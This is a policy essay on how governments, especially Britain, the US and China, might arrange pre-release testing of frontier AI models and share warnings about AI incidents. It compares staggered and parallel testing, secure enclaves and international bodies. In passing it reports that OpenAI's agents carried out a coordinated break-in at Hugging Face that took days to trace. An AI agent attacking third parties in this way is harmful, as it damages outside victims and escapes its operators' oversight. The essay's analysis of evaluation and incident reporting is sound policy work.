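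The October draft gives Beijing a way to act on that complaint. Models already public would stay public, but a company publishing restricted technology for the first time might need at least a simple license. Developers can also choose to keep their best models closed. Foreign governments can test Chinese models without permission today mainly because publishing suits the developers, and a change in business strategy could end this access without any decision about safety.

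### Shared danger or evidence against the rival

Supporters of the incident channel think it can work between governments that distrust each other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that it requires only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable, not "strategic mutual trust". He wants named contacts, a shared classification of incidents and emergency procedures, so that each side can establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials add the more self-interested argument that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

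The sharing rule described earlier also supports a warning channel. A short warning reveals little, so sharing it carries little risk even when the model involved is very capable. Distrust can make the warning more useful, because a suspicious government is more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Giving a rival early access to a model is riskier, because a leak to a rival could do far more damage than a leak to an ally.

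Opponents can point out that each side quickly turns AI's dangers into a case against the other. The United States justified its June restrictions on Anthropic's models partly by the threat from Chinese military intelligence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cited the DeepSeek tests as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation (training one model on another's output). China called the accusation groundless. Around the same time, ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying at an event that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". Less than two weeks later, he proposed the alert system.

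Bessent's two positions are compatible, because a government can race a rival and still want to know when the rival has had an accident. The Cold War agreements rested on that combination. But the rivalry limits what else the countries can share. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips again just before the Shenzhen summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think such measures will test the improvement in relations. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

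The two countries also have a poor record with crisis lines. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In August 2022, China suspended regular military talks on safety at sea because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. Soviet and American naval officers mostly kept meeting through worse disputes. This history suggests that a channel officials use only in emergencies may fail when they first need it, which supports the argument in the title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

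According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche thinks the main weakness is the lack of shared criteria. Without them, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Even with shared criteria, a government could carry out a cyberattack and blame a runaway agent. The country given that explanation would want logs or an outside investigation, which might reveal how the model works. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in suggests that independent investigators can publish a good deal without revealing this, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept investigators chosen by the other.

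AI incidents are harder for governments to report than most Cold War incidents were, because private companies are involved. A navy usually knows when its ship has been in a collision, but OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated agents attacking it, and the White House could not have explained the attack because nobody in the American government or at OpenAI yet knew whose agents they were. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan leaves out private companies. The channel would work better if a government could also use it to ask whether an attack came from the other country's developers, and if those developers had to search their records and answer within hours.

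## Ways to arrange testing so that access survives an incident

A government can learn of an accident through a warning channel without seeing the model involved, but it needs access to the model to test it. In September 2026, a request from a White House office interrupted AISI's access for 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. Governments could arrange testing in at least five ways, which differ in how much a foreign government sees and who can stop the work after a frightening incident.

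| Arrangement | What the foreign government sees | What could leak | Who can stop it in a crisis | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home review first, with a deadline for partners | The model, some days late | The model or its abilities | Host government or developer | British tests before release, but no public deadline |
| Simultaneous testing | The same version on the same day | The same, from several places at once | Host government or developer | Two British-American tests in 2024 |
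| Work inside the host's secure facility | The model, on the host's computers | What testers remember, and their own secret questions | Host government, at once | METR's six days at OpenAI |
| Common methods, with results exchanged | Scores, but not the model | Test tasks and findings | Each government, for its own results | Work continued throughout 2026 |
| Mutual recognition | A certificate or report | The contents of the report | Either government | None for frontier models |

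### Home review with a deadline for partners

The smallest change to American practice would be a deadline for sharing models with partner institutes. The developer would give its model to the home agency on day 1 and to the partners on a fixed later date, say day 11, even if the home agency had not finished testing. Under the September request, AISI would have waited until American officials said they were done. With a deadline, a named official could still delay the transfer by objecting in writing, but the objection would lapse after a set time unless renewed.

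American merger law has a similar default. Companies that notify the government of a large merger can normally complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information, which can add months to the wait. A testing deadline could be extended in the same way, so governments would need to limit extensions as well as set the first deadline.

Partners also need a guaranteed number of days to test before launch. If the home agency takes the 30 days in the June executive order and a partner then needs 10, the developer has to wait 40 days or release the model before the partner finishes. Developers would probably prefer a shorter home review.

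AISI's tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that two consecutive reviews can fit before a launch, though nobody has published how many days each one took. An ally would also have trouble proving that it qualified for a deadline. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticizes the executive order for setting no criteria for a "trusted partner" and for letting the same body set the testing standards and decide which models fall under them, with no outsider to catch its errors. A partner institute with a firm date could provide that outside check.

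### Testing at the same time

In simultaneous testing, the developer gives every participating institute the same version of the model on the same day. The institutes can divide the work or repeat each other's tests, and they compare findings before launch.

The time this saves depends on how often developers release models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the model Google released on November 18 was its fourth in seven weeks, about one every 12 days. Suppose three governments each need 10 days with a model.

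| | In turn | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Last government starts | Day 0 + 20 | Day 0 |
| Last government finishes | Day 30 | Day 10 |
| Newer models that have arrived by then | Two | None |
| Governments holding the model at once | One | Three |

Taking turns would not create a growing backlog, because each team would finish one model two days before the next arrived. But from day 24 to day 30 the three governments would be testing three different models, and the last government would be testing a model that already had two successors. If each test took 15 days, every team would fall three days further behind with each release, even if the teams worked in parallel. Google is also only one of several developers.

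Testers could save time by running a short set of tasks first, and the full tests only if the short set showed a change. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, one point above its predecessor, so a full examination might have found little new. But one ability can improve sharply without much change in a general score, so the short set would have to measure hacking and other dangerous abilities directly.

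Letting three governments hold a model at once may be only slightly riskier than having them take turns. If each has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, the figure used in the sharing rule described earlier, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 percent either way. Taking turns is safer only if the host notices the first leak before passing the model on, and 10 days is a short time to detect a careful theft.

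Parallel testing also leaves more governments with findings if the host stops it halfway. If an incident on day 5 led Washington to end all foreign access, each partner would keep five days of its own findings. If they had been taking turns, two of the three governments would have none.

Joint testing has become politically harder since the British and American institutes tested two unreleased models together in late 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that American withdrawal from joint testing has made the international network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That judgement is too harsh on the network's methods work, which produced its first guidance document three months later, but the network still cannot arrange for its members to get access to an unreleased model on the same day.

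### Working inside the host's secure facility

A host that will not send a model abroad can invite foreign testers to work on site. It vets a few named people, gives them passes and computers, monitors their work, and reviews what they take home. The testers may get access to a less restricted model this way than they could in their own country.

The host can end the visit the same day by canceling the passes. It also learns what the visitors ask, so a British weapons specialist who tests a model on an American machine may reveal what Britain does and doesn't know about a weapon. A search at the door can't remove what testers remember. British scientists were able to use what they remembered of their work at Los Alamos after Congress cut them off.

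In August, METR and Redwood Research produced a detailed report in six days at OpenAI's offices, although OpenAI decided what they could examine. Britain has longer experience with a similar arrangement. From 2010, security-cleared British staff examined equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei at a center in Banbury that Huawei paid for. They found serious flaws, but for years they could not confirm that the code they had examined matched the code in the products Huawei shipped. In 2020, after new American sanctions on Huawei, the British government decided to remove the company from the country's 5G networks. AI testers would also have trouble confirming that the model they examined matches the one in use, since a developer can change it after they leave.

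Visits are also hard to repeat for every release. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that outside access typically requires long legal agreements, a secure building or tight limits on what researchers can ask. A permanent team would not have to negotiate each visit. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* argues for teams that work inside and alongside the laboratories, and mentions an earlier team that lacked the money and access to do so. A foreign government would need money, access and the host's consent to keep its staff there through a crisis.

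### Testing a model without holding it

Remote access is cheaper. The tester sends tasks over a secure connection and receives the answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. A thief who broke into the tester's office would not find the weights, but might find records of the model's capabilities or a password that still worked.

Testers can also log who used the model and what they asked, which helps investigators trace a leak. To keep an agent from attacking real people, they can run it in an isolated test environment that has no connection to the outside world, or only to a short list of approved sites. AISI's July agents had open internet access, so secure storage of the weights would not have stopped them.

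Remote access and logs protect the developer more than the tester. If the developer can read the tester's questions, it can train the next model to do well on them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for secure testing overlook this risk. Governments' questions may also contain classified information.

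A secure enclave can hide each side's secrets from the other. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory and produces a signed description of the software it runs. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a test works:

1. One party starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer.
2. Both parties check the signed description to confirm that the enclave runs the software they agreed on.
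3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the questions and the grading code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. An automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed.

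Google tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI, a nonprofit AI verification institute, tested it with questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. A 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic had used a public model and public biology questions, so neither side risked revealing a secret.

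The pilot is good evidence that the method can work on a commercial model. In early 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called enclaves the most promising option but left open whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. But Google's test ran on a single chip, and Trask and colleagues still have to extend the method to models that need many connected machines. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does.

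A government would have to trust Google a good deal. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against the user, but in this pilot the cloud company also owned the model. Google's service both signed and verified the proof of what was running. Some of Google's code also stayed closed to inspection, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, but an intelligence agency with classified questions might not.

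The party that starts an enclave has only one special power, which is to turn it off. If AISI started one, Anthropic would still have to upload the model and approve the code, so the White House could prevent the test by asking Anthropic to refuse. Enclaves reduce the risk of a leak, which weakens one reason for withholding a model, but they cannot force a host to share it. They also suit fixed sets of questions better than long attempts to bring out an agent's best performance, because in those attempts testers keep changing their code and would need approval each time.

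### Common methods with results exchanged

Governments can also test models separately. They agree on tasks and scoring, each institute tests the models it can access, and they exchange the results. An institute without access to a model sees only other institutes' scores for it. No single government can end this arrangement, although each can withhold its own results.

Shared testing software is the part of international testing that best survived the disputes of 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Once an institute has downloaded Inspect, neither the US nor the British government can take it away.

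Results are more sensitive than methods. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the British and American institutes share three kinds of information differently:

- **By default:** testing and risk standards, software such as Inspect, and definitions of an AI incident.
- **Case by case:** detailed methods, and test results once the model is public.
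- **Only with trusted allies, if at all:** access to unreleased models, their test results before launch, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers.

Thurnherr reasons that leaked results can point a rival towards promising research, and that methods for bringing out a dangerous ability also help people who want to misuse it. Her proposal is sensible for ordinary times, but after an incident the most useful information is in the last group. A short warning without technical details would fit her scheme, since she allows less detailed reports to be shared.

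She also warns that institutes that share everything may end up with the same blind spots. If they all use the same hacking tasks and those tasks miss an ability, clean results from ten institutes are no more reassuring than a clean result from one. But new tasks can be expensive to make. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluation company that was asked for a harder hacking test. The company would have had to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Institutes could split the cost, but every government that received the flaws could also use them for spying.

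### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition saves the most work but requires the most trust. The two authorities first examine each other's laboratories and methods, then agree which tests they will accept, and for which models. Little can leak after that, because the second authority never has access to the model. But the second authority inherits any mistake the first one makes, as European regulators did with the 737 MAX.

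No two governments have such an agreement for frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which scores countries' AI rules, instead checks for foundations: whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement, whether the country has signed an AI cooperation agreement with another, and whether it has rules for AI services from abroad. Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent to run certain tests, but not that those tests would find a dangerous model.

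Researchers disagree about how reassuring it is when a model fails a test of a dangerous ability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the view that such a model is probably safe in that respect, whereas one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that testing can show an ability is present but never that it is absent. Both can be right about different tests, because failing an easy biology quiz is good evidence that a model can't help build a weapon, but a model that fails a hard hacking task might have succeeded if the testers had kept trying.

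Governments could start with partial recognition. If CAISSI reports that a model can break into a hospital network, Britain can act on the finding immediately, because acting on a false alarm does relatively little harm. If CAISSI finds nothing, Britain could still ask to run its own tests. This would save less work than full recognition, but it would not require Britain to trust an American all-clear in the middle of a crisis.

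### Proposals for an international testing body

An international body could in theory replace these separate bargains. On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends on December 31, so the work will fall to his successor.

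In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes building an International AI Agency in stages. The existing institutes would first test models and strengthen their network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at summits, monitor compliance and finally try out data center inspections. Countries that refused the safeguards could not import the most advanced chips.

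*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would create a stronger body, which could require tests of the models the treaty still allowed. Member governments would need the owner's consent to access one another's models. The body's director could share detailed findings with members or the public if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A finding about ordinary hacking would not obviously qualify, so members might learn less from this body than AISI learns from its own tests.

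To be useful after an incident, a testing body would need to receive models before release and confirm that the tested version is the one the developer launches. It would also need permission to tell its members what it finds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to make inspections less intrusive, in which a developer makes a specific claim and gives inspectors just enough access to check it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could prove a test had run on the right model while hiding both the model and the test. These devices could also run automated tests at intervals during training, when the developer can still change course.

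An obvious objection is that inspectors could learn secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a hypothetical technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries. American officials will worry about what Chinese inspectors could pass on to their government, but China has little reason to trust the findings if none of the staff are Chinese. Hardware that releases only the result of a test would ease this problem if both sides trusted its makers.

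Speed is harder to fix. Writing in September 2024, Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year. Google's four releases in seven weeks may not have come from four separate runs, but they still gave testers four models to examine. A committee that needed its members' approval for each test would fall behind within a month. Belfield thinks building the institutions could take years or decades.

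Most people who can evaluate a frontier model work for the developers, and most of the rest work in a few countries. An international body could hire some of these experts and share their knowledge with all its members, as the IAEA does with nuclear engineering, but it would have to pay enough to attract them. Until then, poorer members would vote on findings they could not check.

The greatest obstacle is the host government's veto. The comparison with the IAEA is misleading because its compulsory inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI body would need to inspect the most powerful countries first, and the United States has already rejected a new global structure for governing AI. Belfield's penalty, the loss of advanced chips, would also be difficult to use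 against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes offering countries access to AI in return for compliance, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology, but concedes that such agreements are hard to enforce when tensions rise. A testing body would matter most at those times, and a modest mandate might be its best protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that rivals are reluctant to limit their own AI development unless they can check that others are doing the same. A body that only tested models and reported on them would require less restraint, so it could begin with a few willing countries.

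### What countries without a frontier developer can offer or demand

Countries without a frontier developer have no strong model to exchange, but some control things that developers need. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that controlling part of the AI supply chain is valuable in almost any future. This control matters most if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheaper ones, because Washington would then have the most reason to restrict access.

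Threatening to deny market access would be less effective in that future, because a country would have no good substitute for a model it banned. A narrower rule would be less disruptive. For example, a country could allow general sales but keep a new model out of hospitals, banks and power stations until its own institute had tested it for 20 days. This would give developers a reason to provide early access, but it would not help with models they don't offer abroad, such as Mythos 5.1.

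Small countries would do better to set such conditions together, since a developer might skip one small market rather than delay a launch. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

They can also offer useful work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers about $10 million for projects on the subject, suggests that these countries could serve as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers. Singapore, which has no frontier developer, has already done something like this. It contributed questions that Google could not easily have written and got a test of a closed model in return. The model was old, so the example does not show that Google would do the same before a major launch.

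Some Europeans hope for a larger bargain. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that Europe's industrial data and expertise could complement American models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen its dependence on them. Her objection is serious for testing too, because a factory's reliance on an American model gives the developer a reason to keep selling to Europe but also makes European governments more afraid of losing access and so less likely to insist on testing the model first.

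A government can at least make a loss of access visible. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when a developer refuses to let AISI test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Parliament could require AISI to report each refusal and, for every other major model, when it received the model and whether the filters were off. Ministers may resist, because AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it would be naming. But the law would not need American consent, and Parliament would find out if a developer or the White House ended British access.
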